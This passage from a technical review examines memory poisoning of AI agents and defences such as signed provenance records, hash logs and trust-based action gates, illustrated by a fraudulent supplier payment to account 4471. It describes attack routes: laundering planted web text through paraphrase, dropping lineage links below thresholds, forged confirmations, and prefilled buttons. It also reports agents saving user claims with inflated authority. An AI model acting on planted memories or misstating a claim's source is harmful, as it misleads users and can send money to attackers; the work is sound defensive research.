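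Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied overconfident notes on a larger scale in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, using 1,600 tasks, 16 models and the agents HERMES and OpenClaw. A user makes a doubtful claim in one chat, and the agent then answers neutral questions in a new one. In one task, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends "Sentimental Archiving", which means keeping everything. The agent saves this as a preference. When it later writes a decluttering guide for a client, it tells the client to catalogue every item.

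In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning an opinion into a background fact. In 25.0%, it dropped the attribution to the user. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. Part of that gap may exist because agents tend to save claims they already accept. But the gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task, and editing the note reduced the agents' reliance on it, so the note itself probably has some effect. Newer models did better overall, but their failure rate was still higher with a saved note (40.8%) than without one (16.8%).

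### Links that no source supports

A note can combine facts that each have a source into a claim that has none. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The history supports this note only if it shows that the user moved there, that there was a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. In a case from their data, Sharon Brown hoped to start a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social circle. The memory program wrote that she was actively building the academy and that her circle was supporting the effort.

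Liu and Zhao checked 400 unedited notes from two collections of long conversations. The passages the memory program cited did not provide enough support for 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51.0% in the other. A search of the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60% of these notes, so they were sound but their citations were incomplete. That left 17–21% of all notes without support. A few of those might have had support that the search missed, since it added at most 12 passages per note.

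Repeated rewriting seems to make notes less accurate. With Gemma as the memory writer, 15.8% of newly written notes misstated whether something was planned, was uncertain or had happened. By the fourth round of rewriting, 78.1% did. Errors about when things happened rose from 8.4% to 69.7%. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

The purchasing agent could make the same mistake with the supplier's details. Suppose the supplier emailed the firm to say that it was changing banks, and the agent separately saw account 4471 on the hacked website. The agent might combine the two as "Supplier's new account is 4471" and cite both the email and the page. An employee who opened the email would find that it was genuine, and might well approve the payment without noticing that the email contained no account number.

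## Recording and signing the source when a memory is written

The software around the purchasing agent could have recorded the source of account 4471 when the agent wrote its note, because it still had the web page's address, its text and the time.

Louck tested whether a system can safely skip this step, using a formal model of an agent's memory small enough for a program to check every state it can reach. When the model did not record origins at write time, the program found a way for untrusted text to authorise an action. The model had only three memory slots and at most two sessions, but a larger memory seems unlikely to prevent this.

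### The steps of a write

1. **Identify the channel.** The software establishes how the content arrived. Louck distinguishes the user's prompt, an authenticated tool, the agent's own writing and outside material. A tool can authenticate itself through a connection on which both sides present certificates, an access token that works for only one service, or a signature on each reply.
2. **Assign the origin.** The origin follows from the channel and never from the text. A web page that begins "Message from your accounts department" is still a web page. If the software took the origin from the wording, an attacker could choose it.
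3. **Fill in the record.** The surrounding software should do this, not the model. The software in *MemLineage* keeps a list of what the agent last retrieved and enters those items as possible parents of the next thing the agent writes, so the agent doesn't have to name its own sources.
4. **Sign the record** with the writer's key.
5. **Append it to a log** that allows additions but no silent changes.

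These steps only help if every write goes through them. In *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*, Chalef (2026) recommends a single path into memory, where the model proposes an entry and ordinary application code determines whether to store it. Chalef writes for Zep, which sells memory software, but the advice would apply to any vendor's product.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system whose full checks run on the main write path and are being added gradually to other routes, such as the command line. The paper also reports that code meant to take trust into account when forgetting facts ran for every fact without raising an error, but had no effect because it looked for the trust score in the wrong table. A source label could likewise have no effect if the software fills it in on every entry but never reads it.

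### The record for the supplier note

*MemLineage* gives a concrete format for the last three steps. Filled in for the purchasing agent's note, the record would look like this:

| Field | Value for the supplier note |
|---|---|
| Entry identifier | A unique number |
| Content | "Supplier is paid at account 4471" |
| Writer | The purchasing agent |
| Source hash | Fingerprint of the web page as the agent downloaded it |
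| Context hash | Fingerprint of everything in the model's context at the time |
| Trust level | 3 (external) |
| Parents | The entry that holds the saved web page |
| Weights | 1.0 for that parent |
| Time | The moment of writing |
| Nonce | 16 fresh bytes that make the record unique |
| Signature | Computed from all the fields above with the purchasing agent's key |

The web page needs its own entry, because the parent field can only point to other entries. That entry would list an external party, such as the supplier's website, as its writer. Since websites don't normally sign their pages for other people's agents, the firm's software would have to sign the entry on the website's behalf.

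The trust levels are 0 (trusted), 1 (derived from trusted material), 2 (derived from untrusted material) and 3 (external). A note that directly summarizes a web page gets a 3 rather than a 2, because the formula in *MemLineage* gives it the level of the least trusted parent that counts. Whether a parent counts depends on its weight, an estimate of how much it influenced the note. In the simplest version, everything the agent had in view gets full weight.

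The firm needs to keep a copy of the page as well as the source hash, because nobody can turn a hash back into text. With the hash alone, the firm can show that the page has changed but not what it used to say.

The record has one time field, for the moment of writing. Chalef recommends storing a second time, for when the event took place. Many memory programs settle conflicts in favour of the newer claim, so an attacker can replace a verified account number by posting another number with a later effective date. Zep takes the event's date from the content, which an attacker can influence. The application or Zep itself sets the claim's arrival time, which the content cannot alter.

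### What a hash, a signature and a log prove

A **hash** is a checksum (a short code computed from a text) that is hard to forge. Changing 4471 to 4472 in the text produces an entirely different code, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find another text with the same code. A matching hash does not prove who computed it, because an intruder who can edit both an entry and its stored hash can replace them together so the two still match.

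A **digital signature** prevents this by using a pair of keys. The writer keeps the private key and uses it to compute the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In *MemLineage*, changing any field makes the signature invalid, so an intruder in the store cannot relabel the web page as trusted.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this record, but it doesn't prove that the entry is true or show what the writer relied on. The record's source and parent fields are the signer's own account of where the content came from, so the signature would still be valid if the software left out the web page.

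Some systems use a keyed tag, which is simpler. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a server uses a secret key to compute a tag from each memory's content, session and time, but not its source. The server later checks the tag with the same key. Anyone who can check a tag can therefore also forge one, so the tag is weak evidence to an outsider.

A **hash chain** fixes the order of records. Each link is the hash of the previous link joined to the new record:

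hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *rᵢ* is record number *i*, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Editing record 40 changes link 40 and every link after it, so anyone who saved the latest link beforehand can detect the change. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all those links, and then the edit is detectable only if someone else has a copy of one of the originals.

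A **Merkle log** offers similar protection with much shorter proofs. The software hashes the records, hashes those codes in pairs, and repeats this until a single code, the root, represents the whole log. With four records whose hashes are h₁ to h₄:

root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

To show that record 3 is in the log, its holder supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and the checker recomputes the root. For a log of a million records, about 20 codes are enough. The proof shows that the record was in the log when someone fixed that root, but not that the record is accurate or that the log contains everything that happened.

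*MemLineage* takes its log design from Certificate Transparency, a system of logs for website certificates. When a memory is deleted, the log keeps the original item and adds a marker with the entry's number and the reason for the deletion. The log's root stays on the machine that runs the agent, which protects the firm from an intruder in the memory store but doesn't protect outsiders from the firm.

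*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), a draft specification for agent records, reserves the word "anchored" for a log whose root an outside service has registered, with a receipt that others can check. Even then, as one of the draft's headings puts it, "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty", because the software could have recorded a falsehood to begin with.

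None of this takes much time. A complete write in *MemLineage* took 214 microseconds, while a typical call to a large model takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Inclusion proofs may become slow in a large store, though. Producing one took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 microseconds with 256 entries. This 18-fold increase suggests that the program rebuilds the whole tree for each proof, which a better implementation could avoid. *MemLineage* attributes the increase to the extra levels of the tree, but the number of levels only doubles, from four to eight.

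### What signing stops on its own

*MemLineage* includes a baseline to test signatures alone. The baseline signs and logs every entry but does not track what the entry came from, and it stopped one of three families of attack.

The baseline stopped one of the three families of attack, in which the attacker inserts entries under a name that has no registered key. The software discards these entries because it can't verify their signatures. The baseline let the other two families through. In one, the attacker sends content along a route the agent accepts, such as a tool's reply or an uploaded document, and the system signs the entry with the agent's own key. In the other, the agent reads planted text and signs its own summary of it.

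The tests followed a fixed script without a live model, so each attack either always worked or never did. They show which gaps exist but not how often attacks using them would succeed against a real agent.

Another scripted test closely resembles the supplier's case. In one session, an agent reads a vendor's document and saves a summary under the user's name. In the next, it retrieves only the summary and tries to send an email because of it. The summary's signature was genuine, but its record listed no parents and so did not link it to the vendor's document. The signature-only system listed the summary as trusted, and the email went out.

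*MemLineage* also ran six banking attacks from the AgentDojo test suite with a live model, in a setup designed to make the agent gullible. All six succeeded when signatures were the only defence, just as they did with no defence. These attacks took place within a single session, so they are weaker evidence about memory.

Sharma found the same division in tests on 15 business scenarios. Keyed tags cut the success rate of attacks that use untagged entries from 93–100% to zero. But an attacker with an ordinary account gets valid tags, because the server tags whatever comes through its normal write path. To limit those attacks, Sharma relies on a separate method that compares answers based on random samples of the memories.

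Signing is therefore a good defence against someone who breaks into the database. It does not protect against the outsider in the supplier's case, who never touches the database, because the agent signs the note for them.

### Whether the channel is identified correctly

All these labels depend on the software recording the source correctly in the first place. Louck's guarantees, for example, hold only if the channel is authentic and the software labels it correctly.

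A thief who copies the purchasing agent's private key can sign a false entry as the agent, and every check will pass. *MemLineage* assumes that keys stay secret. A log helps somewhat after the theft is discovered, because the thief can backdate an entry but cannot place it in the log ahead of a root that someone outside already holds. An investigator who knows when the theft took place can then set aside everything the key signed later. In Sharma's system, however, replacing the key invalidates every earlier memory.

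A compromised tool is harder to contain. If someone breaks into the firm's accounting program and changes the supplier's account to 4471, the program's connection is still authentic and its reply still gets a trusted label. Louck argues that the damage is limited because two independent trusted parties must confirm a value before the agent acts on it. But the published procedure requires this only when the value comes from an untrusted memory. A number taken directly from the compromised program has a trusted label, so the procedure allows the payment without a second check. The rule helps if the program only confirms a number the agent found elsewhere. Louck acknowledges that a fully compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk.

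*MemLineage* sensibly describes tool output as "semi-trusted", but none of the four trust levels in the record fits that description. An operator would have to classify the accounting program's replies as either trusted or external, and either choice would sometimes be wrong.

A prefilled link, such as a "Summarize with AI" button, gets a company's text labeled as the user's without a break-in, because Louck's list of origins and the list of writers in *MemLineage* each have a single value for the user.

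The rule about channels needs finer categories here. A provider could split the user's channel into typed, pasted, uploaded and prefilled text, and treat only typed text as the user's own words by default. Text prefilled by the buttons would then no longer count as the user's own. A preference that the user wrote elsewhere and pasted in would also be downgraded, but that seems tolerable if the assistant can ask about it.

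An imported memory file is easier to recognise, because the provider knows the text came through its import page. But the file contains many entries, each with its own origin. If the software labels them all as the user's statements, it attributes an account number from a hacked website to the user. Labelling them all as untrusted would stop the assistant from relying on preferences the user did express. Zep's sample code stores a support ticket with the status "unreviewed", and imported entries could start with the same status.

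A signature on the file would show that it had not changed since the previous assistant exported it, provided the new assistant already knew the previous assistant's public key. Ferro and Schrock (2026), in *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery*, warn that a key supplied with a record is no basis for trust. Anyone can invent a memory file, sign it with a new key and enclose that key. Even a genuine export would contain "Supplier is paid at account 4471" without the website it came from if the previous assistant had never recorded that source.

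### Formats and draft standards

W3C PROV, a general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium for describing provenance, represents a history as entities, activities and agents. It was not designed for AI memory, but in the supplier's case, the web page and the note are entities, writing the summary is an activity, and the purchasing program is the agent.

*Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) applies these concepts loosely in a format for AI memory. Its provenance record includes the source, the actor, the activity, the evidence, the parent, and separate times for observing something and recording it. It also records the source's own confidence separately from the system's confidence in the claim. This would preserve a source's "probably", which memory programs tend to drop. Changing the provenance creates a new version of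 the entry, so the earlier account is kept. Signatures are optional in this format.

Infantado and Leroux's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. They point out that their draft is not a standard, and drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them. Several other drafts from 2026 cover parts of the same problem.

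Some proposals cover moving memory between services. Ferro (2026), in *The ApertoMemory Format*, specifies signed and encrypted memory entries that a user can export as a single file. Minh (2026), in *Memory Interchange Bundle Format for AI Agents*, proposes a bundle for carrying preferences, decisions and procedures from one service to another. Outside the task force, Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), in *Memory Belongs to the User*, propose an open format for the same purpose.

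Other drafts cover records of what an agent did. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for session details and exchanged messages. *The Agent Record* (Maintainer, 2026) proposes logs that outside witnesses countersign, which would address the problem that a log's owner can rewrite it. According to Maintainer, no deployed standard lets an outsider verify that an agent's memory is intact without trusting the agent's operator or platform.

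Rampalli proposes that a payment record show what the agent did, whether it had permission, and why it believed it should act. To record the agent's reasons, the proposal relies on a companion format that labels every memory with a class of source and quarantines content that does not come from the user's own intent. The operator can state that no quarantined memory influenced the payment, but Rampalli treats that statement as unverified until someone checks it against the memory log.

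Ferro and Schrock cover a narrower step, between retrieving a memory and giving it to the model. Their record contains hashes of the exact text a memory program sent out, in order, and counts of the entries it left out, with the reasons. A fixed field marks the model's use of the text as "NOT_ESTABLISHED". For the €18,400 payment, such a record could prove that the memory program had sent the note about account 4471 for the agent's use, but not that the agent relied on it. Two separately written programs produced identical records for one test case, so the format is at least precise enough to implement.

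These proposals overlap, and an entry that met one format might not meet another. They also differ on whether an entry has a field for the web page it came from, which is the most important information for tracing a planted memory. A file can be portable, encrypted and signed without that field.

### What current assistants show

When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT, it told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026) reported that by January 2026, a Sources feature let users jump from a reply to the earlier chats it drew on.

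According to OpenAI's current help page, Sources can list a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or a connected email. Depending on the item, the user may be able to open it, correct it, delete it or mark it as irrelevant. If the user shares the conversation through a link, the recipient doesn't see the list.

This feature shows what a reply drew on, which may not be where the information originally came from. If the item is a past chat or an email, the user can read the original. If it is a saved memory, the user sees the memory, but the help page describes no link from it to the chat or document behind it. ChatGPT also stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat can remove the best evidence of a memory's source while leaving the memory in place.

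Claude's users can check the content of their memories by opening a panel or asking Claude to write them out word for word. But Anthropic's instructions for importing and exporting memory do not mention a source for each entry or a label for imported entries. Developers on Anthropic's platform can see more, because the platform records the operations on each memory.

Instead of pasting a list of memories into Gemini, users can upload their full chat history exported from ChatGPT or Claude. This is better for provenance in principle, because Google receives the conversations themselves and could link each new memory to the message it came from. But the file still passes through the user's computer, and unless the exporting service has signed it, Google could not detect an edit from the file alone.

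An employee who found the supplier note among ChatGPT's saved memories could correct or delete it. But they would have to find the original chat, if it still existed, to learn that account 4471 came from a web page.

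## Tracing derived memories and limiting what they may authorise

The employee who asks for the €18,400 payment is unlikely to check where account 4471 came from, so the firm's software has to. Any note the agent makes from the web page should keep the page's low standing, however the agent words it, and an action gate should check that standing before the agent sends the payment. Neither step requires the software to decide whether the account number is correct.

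Louck traces this approach to work on data integrity from the 1970s. In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one variable to the next, but a language model writes new sentences, so nobody can say for certain which parts of its context a note came from. The main proposals differ largely in how they handle that uncertainty.

### Passing distrust along weighted links

In *MemLineage*, the link from each parent to a new entry *c* carries the parent's estimated influence as a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The trust level of *c* is

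trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

where τ is a threshold the operator sets. Higher levels mean less trust, and only parents with links above τ count. If a chain starts with an external entry and every link in it is above τ, the last entry must also be untrusted, because each link passes on at least the level before it.

In the supplier's case, if the link between the note and the saved web page counts, the note inherits level 3 from the page and the gate stops the payment. The operator can set the gate to refuse outright, ask the employee, or replace the account number with one from a trusted source, such as an earlier bill. Replacing the number would defeat the fraud, but it would send the money to the wrong account if the supplier really had changed banks.

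Instead of giving full weight to everything in view, the software can have a second language model judge each parent's influence, and this is where the threshold starts to matter. Suppose the agent keeps rewriting the supplier note, first into a session summary, then into a monthly digest and so on. *MemLineage* works through a chain in which the judge gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the one before:

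| Link | Weight | Counts at τ = 0.10 | Counts at τ = 0.30 | Counts at τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.309 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.216 | yes | no | no |

The fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.216, which is below the threshold of 0.30, so it isn't counted. That leaves the fifth note with no counted parent, and by default the software gives such an entry level 0. Account 4471 goes from the least trusted level to the most trusted in a single step, and the payment goes through.

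A higher threshold is more permissive, although it sounds stricter. An operator who tested only one round of rewriting could settle on 0.30 and see nothing wrong. The researchers scripted the judge's scores, so the decline in the weights is an assumption, and the example doesn't show how quickly a real judge would lose track of a source.

An attacker could also try to weaken the links. *MemLineage* reports that the harmful action went ahead when the agent saved a note without recording its parent, and when the untrusted parent's weight was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30. The paper proposes stricter options, in which an operator can refuse sensitive actions based on entries without parents, count every link above zero, or lower the threshold for long chains. Together these close the gaps in the paper's tests, but the first option also blocks an email instruction that the user saved directly,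 because that entry has no parents either.

Giving everything a weight of 1 avoids the threshold problem but treats too much content as untrusted. If the agent has an unrelated web page open while it notes down the user's instruction, the instruction is labelled external. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of sessions. If every item from a session gets the worst label in it, no source is missed, but an interactive agent becomes impractical. Labelling items one by one is more usable, but an attacker can write text that obscures which source supports what. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), labels that survive rewriting without blocking much of an agent's useful work still need research.

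### No more authority than the least trusted source

Xu and colleagues use no weights. Their firewall looks at individual claims within a memory, such as "this supplier uses account 4471", and limits each one to the authority of its least trusted support:

auth(q, m) ⪯ min { auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ ∈ supp(q) }

Here *q* is a claim in the memory *m*, supp(*q*) is the set of observations that support it, and ⪯ means "has no more authority than". The order of trust is

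unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user confirmed < system

A claim can move up this order only if the platform records an event that permits the move, such as a user's confirmation for the same target and the same kind of action. The words "confirmed by the user" inside a memory do not move a claim up.

Each action then requires a minimum level:

| Kind of action | Minimum authority | Examples |
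|---|---|---|
| Reading | External | Searching, inspecting a page |
| Navigation | User history | Opening a saved workflow |
| Outside effect | User confirmed | Sending an email, deleting a file |
| Purchase | User confirmed | Paying, booking |
| Credentials | User confirmed | Changing a password |

Before the €18,400 is sent, the firewall compares the account number in the payment request with the records attached to the retrieved memories. If several memories match, it uses the least trusted of them. If the match is unclear, it uses the least trusted retrieved memory. Account 4471 is labelled "external", but a payment requires "user confirmed", so the firewall refuses the payment or asks the employee to confirm it.

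Rewording the note as "User pays this supplier at account 4471" makes no difference, because the firewall checks the note's provenance record, not its wording. Even if the note did come from the user's history, it would fail, because that source is one level too low to authorise a payment. Under the same rule, the note that cited both the supplier's genuine email and the hacked website doesn't get a higher level from combining them, because both sources are external.

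*ClawMMU* (2026), a separate design, has almost the same rule but counts the model as a source with the lowest authority, because planted text can influence what the model writes. As a result, no note the agent writes can justify an action until the memory's owner approves that note, directly or in advance.

### Two confirmations or a fresh approval

Louck calls his design TMA-NM ("Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable"). When the system writes an entry, it sets what that entry may authorise based on its origin. External content cannot justify any action, the agent's own writing may inform an answer, and content from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action. A note made from external content is still treated as external.

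Unlike the firewall, TMA-NM lets outside information drive an action without the user if enough trusted parties vouch for it. The procedure for a payment is:

1. Take the value that matters for security, here the account number.
2. Find the retrieved untrusted memories that point to this value. If there are none, allow the payment.
3. Count the independent trusted parties that support the value. If there are at least two, raise the authority of those memories and allow the payment.
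4. Otherwise, look for a fresh approval from the user for this exact payment. If there is one, use it up and allow the payment.
5. If there is none, refuse.

For account 4471, step 2 finds the supplier note and step 3 finds no person, so the payment is held until the employee approves it. An approval covers a specific tool, account, amount and time, and can be used only once. If an attacker changed the account after the employee approved the payment, the approval would become invalid.

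If the supplier had really changed banks, the firm's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank could together clear the payment. They would count as independent only if they had different identities, belonged to different organisations or administrative domains, and did not draw on the same source. A register that someone had updated from the supplier's website would fail the last condition, but the software could detect this only if it knew where the register's data came from.

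The same gap affects tools. TMA-NM cannot track what happens inside a tool, so it gives the tool's output the standing of the least trusted material the agent passed in. That works when the agent gives the web page to a trusted program and gets the number back. But if the accounting program fetches the website itself, the agent passes in only the supplier's name, and nothing in the call looks untrusted. The safeguard is a list of tools whose answers the firm accepts as authoritative, and someone has to know enough about the accounting program to keep it off that list.

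### What the separation theorem proves

Louck argues that some defences fail because of the kind of evidence they use, however well someone tunes them. His "separation theorem" concerns the small formal model mentioned earlier, in which an attacker can launder memories. A violation occurs when untrusted memory causes a consequential action without two independent confirmations or a fresh approval. The theorem has three parts:

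- If the gate relies on content, or on links that rewriting can erase, a violation is possible. The checking program found one in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- If the system doesn't record origins at write time, a violation is possible, as described earlier.
- If it does record them and the gate follows the procedure above, none of the model's 3,270 reachable states contains a violation.

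Because the model is so small, Louck ran a further check meant to extend the result to larger ones. The program started from every state that satisfied the safety condition, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that no single step would violate the condition. Louck argues by hand that no step depends on the number of slots or sessions. The argument looks sound, but no program has verified it for a memory of unlimited size.

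The proof's assumption that software assigns the right origin to each new sentence seems a more serious limitation. In the model, paraphrasing can change a memory's text and links but never its origin, whereas real software has to work out the origin. Louck acknowledges that this could go wrong when an agent puts a value together from several fragments. If the outsider posted "44" on one page and "71" on another, the software might not connect the combined number to either page.

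The lineage result covers only links that an attacker's rewriting can erase. With all weights set to 1, *MemLineage* keeps the link to a page in the agent's view no matter how the agent paraphrases it. Louck holds that a lineage system that firmly carried origins forward would be a version of TMA-NM, not a rival to it. That is reasonable, but it means the theorem supports a certain kind of label more than it supports one product.

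Sharma offers a separate impossibility result for filters that follow fixed rules and look only at a memory's content and the current question. Sharma argues that no such filter can guarantee safety against an attacker with unlimited resources, because some fluent and relevant text containing a false claim will always get through. The proof assumes that the filter accepts any text that clears its thresholds; a filter that rejected everything would be safe but useless. The result supports recording provenance at write time, but it doesn't show that any particular way of using the record is enough.

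### How the defences did in their own tests

In the eight-model test described earlier, Louck compared no defence with four kinds of defence. The scenarios involved payments, purchases, changes of settings and transfers of data. In the averages below, "confirmed" means that two independent trusted parties backed the action:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
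|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring of content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 47% for lineage is an average of very different results. Lineage gave no protection when the agent summarised planted text or a trusted tool repeated it, but it gave complete protection when several planted items appeared to agree.

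Louck also tested TMA-NM with its parts removed one at a time. Without the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence, between 22% and 44% of the time depending on how the attacker had disguised the text. Without the confirmation route, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The confirmation route therefore adds usefulness more than security. Removing the log changed neither attack success nor task completion, as expected, since it only keeps records.

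Louck also attached TMA-NM to the memory program mem0 and tested it with six models on two attack scenarios and two legitimate ones. Attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without the defence and in none of 96 runs with it. The agents completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions both with and without the defence. This test is better evidence for real use than the main benchmark, because mem0 rewrites what it stores. The labels survived because Louck's software kept them in its own record, which mem0 could not alter.

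Most of these attacks were Louck's own, but he also rebuilt four published ones. These four succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence and in none of 1,152 runs with TMA-NM. One of them, Trojan Hippo, plants an instruction to send private data to the attacker. It worked about 78% of the time with or without lineage, because the attacker's address didn't conflict with anything on record.

The confirmation rule fails predictably when an attacker controls enough trusted parties. In tests on three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted party never succeeded, while one who controlled two independent parties succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three confirmations stopped the two-party attack. When the two parties shared an upstream source, the attack succeeded just as often against a simple count of confirmations, but a monitor that checked for shared domains blocked every attempt.

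Xu and colleagues report equally clean results for their firewall. Their largest set of tests built from real agent runs had 629 attacks and 97 user-confirmed actions. The firewall stopped all the attacks and, when the agent retrieved the right memories, allowed the confirmed actions. They also built a small website where an attack counted as successful only if it changed something on the server, such as completing a checkout. All 20 attacks succeeded without a defence. With the firewall, none succeeded and all five legitimate actions went through.

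Removing parts of the firewall showed why it needs both the record and the gate. When the memory text mentioned its source but no gate checked it, attacks in the template scenarios succeeded 97% of the time with one memory writer and 100% with another. With a gate but no reliable record, no attack succeeded, but the gate also blocked every legitimate action in those scenarios.

*MemLineage*'s main result comes from the fixed script described earlier. Signatures alone stopped one of three families of attack, while lineage stopped all three. Lineage also kept the link between the vendor's document and the agent's summary, so the email didn't go out in the later session. These runs gave every link a weight of 1, so they don't test the judge or the choice of threshold.

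The live tests were small. One model sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with *MemLineage*, though with so few trials the true rate with the defence could be as high as 16%. The defence also stopped all six banking attacks on a deliberately gullible agent. When it refused the payment, the agent completed the user's own task in only two of the six cases, the same as with no defence. Replacing the attacker's values with trusted ones raised this to four, but the benchmark supplied the right values. In real use, a bank or billing system would have to supply those values, along with a reliable source label.

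### How much the zeros mean

The gate in TMA-NM follows a fixed rule based on an origin label, and in the main benchmark Louck's software assigns that label correctly every time. An attack that depends on untrusted memory therefore cannot succeed there. Running the benchmark on eight models shows that the code follows the rule, but shows little about how the rule would work in a firm where labels are sometimes wrong.

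Louck rightly points out that a defence which blocked everything would also score zero, and that the 100% for legitimate actions rules this out. But those actions all came with the two confirmations the rule requires. Louck acknowledges that it is an open question how often two independent sources exist for a routine payment. A small firm might have only a supplier register, and then every new account number would go to an employee.

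The firewall's results are even closer to being true by definition, because Xu and colleagues gave the legitimate actions a recorded confirmation and the attacks none, and the firewall checks for that confirmation. Their more informative tests used missing or false records. When 20% of the source records were missing, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate actions allowed fell to about 81%. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks got through, and when 10% of risky actions were wrongly marked as harmless, 11.2% did. So the firewall fails safely when a record is missing but not when it is false. Xu and colleagues exclude false records from the firewall's guarantees.

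Retrieval failures can also cause the firewall to block legitimate actions. With 20 irrelevant memories added and ten memories retrieved per task, the firewall allowed only 79% of legitimate actions, because the agent often failed to retrieve the memory that held the confirmation. Retrieving 20 memories per task raised this to 99%.

Comparisons with rival defences need particular caution because Louck wrote the versions he tested. His lineage defence starts with perfect links but loses them when the agent summarises a page and then treats the summary as trusted. *MemLineage* kept that link in its own two-session test. Louck says he gave each rival the most favourable settings that were still faithful to it, and he published the rules. He also tried a stricter version of lineage that refuses entries with unclear links. On three models, the stricter version cut the success rate of summarised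 attacks from 78% to zero, but attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. It also blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was unclear.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, object to another of these comparisons. Louck modelled the option that tracks data within one session on CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that restrict what an agent may do with untrusted data, and assumed that they treat everything in memory as trusted. Jiang and colleagues argue that the option's failure under that assumption doesn't show that every use of CaMeL or FIDES would fail in the same way. Their point is fair, although they have a competing design. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by not testing these systems, because they had not connected the official software to their memory system.

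### Tests by other researchers

In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested MemLineage and TMA-NM on attacks from MPBench, the benchmark that measured how often planted text reaches an agent's memory. An attack counted as a success if the agent's answer endorsed the planted memory or acted on it. "Recall" is the share of explicit requests to remember something for which the agent could later answer from what it had kept.

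| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: MemLineage | Attack success: TMA-NM | Recall: no defence | Recall: MemLineage | Recall: TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 24.6% | 2.7% | 75.9% | 72.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 45.4% | 2.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 37.4% | 1.4% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 2.0% |

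MemLineage barely helped. TMA-NM blocked nearly all the attacks but also most of what users had asked the agent to remember, which is very different from the results on its own benchmark.

Part of the difference comes from what the test measures. MemLineage is designed to block only sensitive actions and leave recall alone, so a test that also scores answers will make it look weak. TMA-NM also gates actions, and Louck's design allows untrusted memories to appear in answers. Since recall fell so far, Li and colleagues probably applied the rule to answers as well, which would be stricter than Louck intended. On a different test, which used long conversations between two people and no outside documents, TMA-NM did not reduce accuracy.

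Li and colleagues were also promoting a competing defence, SAFE-Mem, which labels each claim with the uses it may serve. The supplier note could support the answer "the website lists account 4471" but not an instruction to pay it. SAFE-Mem kept attack success between 1.5% and 6.2% and recall between 83% and 86%. Like most of the figures here, these come from tests by the system's designers, but they suggest that a defence can remember an outside claim without acting on it.

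*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) provides a small independent test of the principle, though it did not test any of these products. In its tests, a coding assistant ranked memories by source and ignored a false claim from the web that a project had changed databases. When the same claim came through a trusted tool, the assistant accepted it every time. When the claim kept the web's low rank as it passed through the tool, the assistant never accepted it. However, the ranking also led the assistant to reject a correct update from a low-ranked source. In the supplier's case, the equivalent would be rejecting a genuine announcement of new bank details on the supplier's own website.

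### Answers and approvals

None of these gates stops the agent from giving a wrong answer. Louck acknowledges that TMA-NM does not block biased answers and instead shows the source beside them. But a wrong answer can still lead to an action if a person repeats it in a request. Suppose the employee asks which account the supplier uses, reads "4471" and types "Pay €18,400 to account 4471". The number now comes from the user, and all three designs accept a user's own request as authority for a payment. Showing the source beside the answer helps only if the employee notices it.

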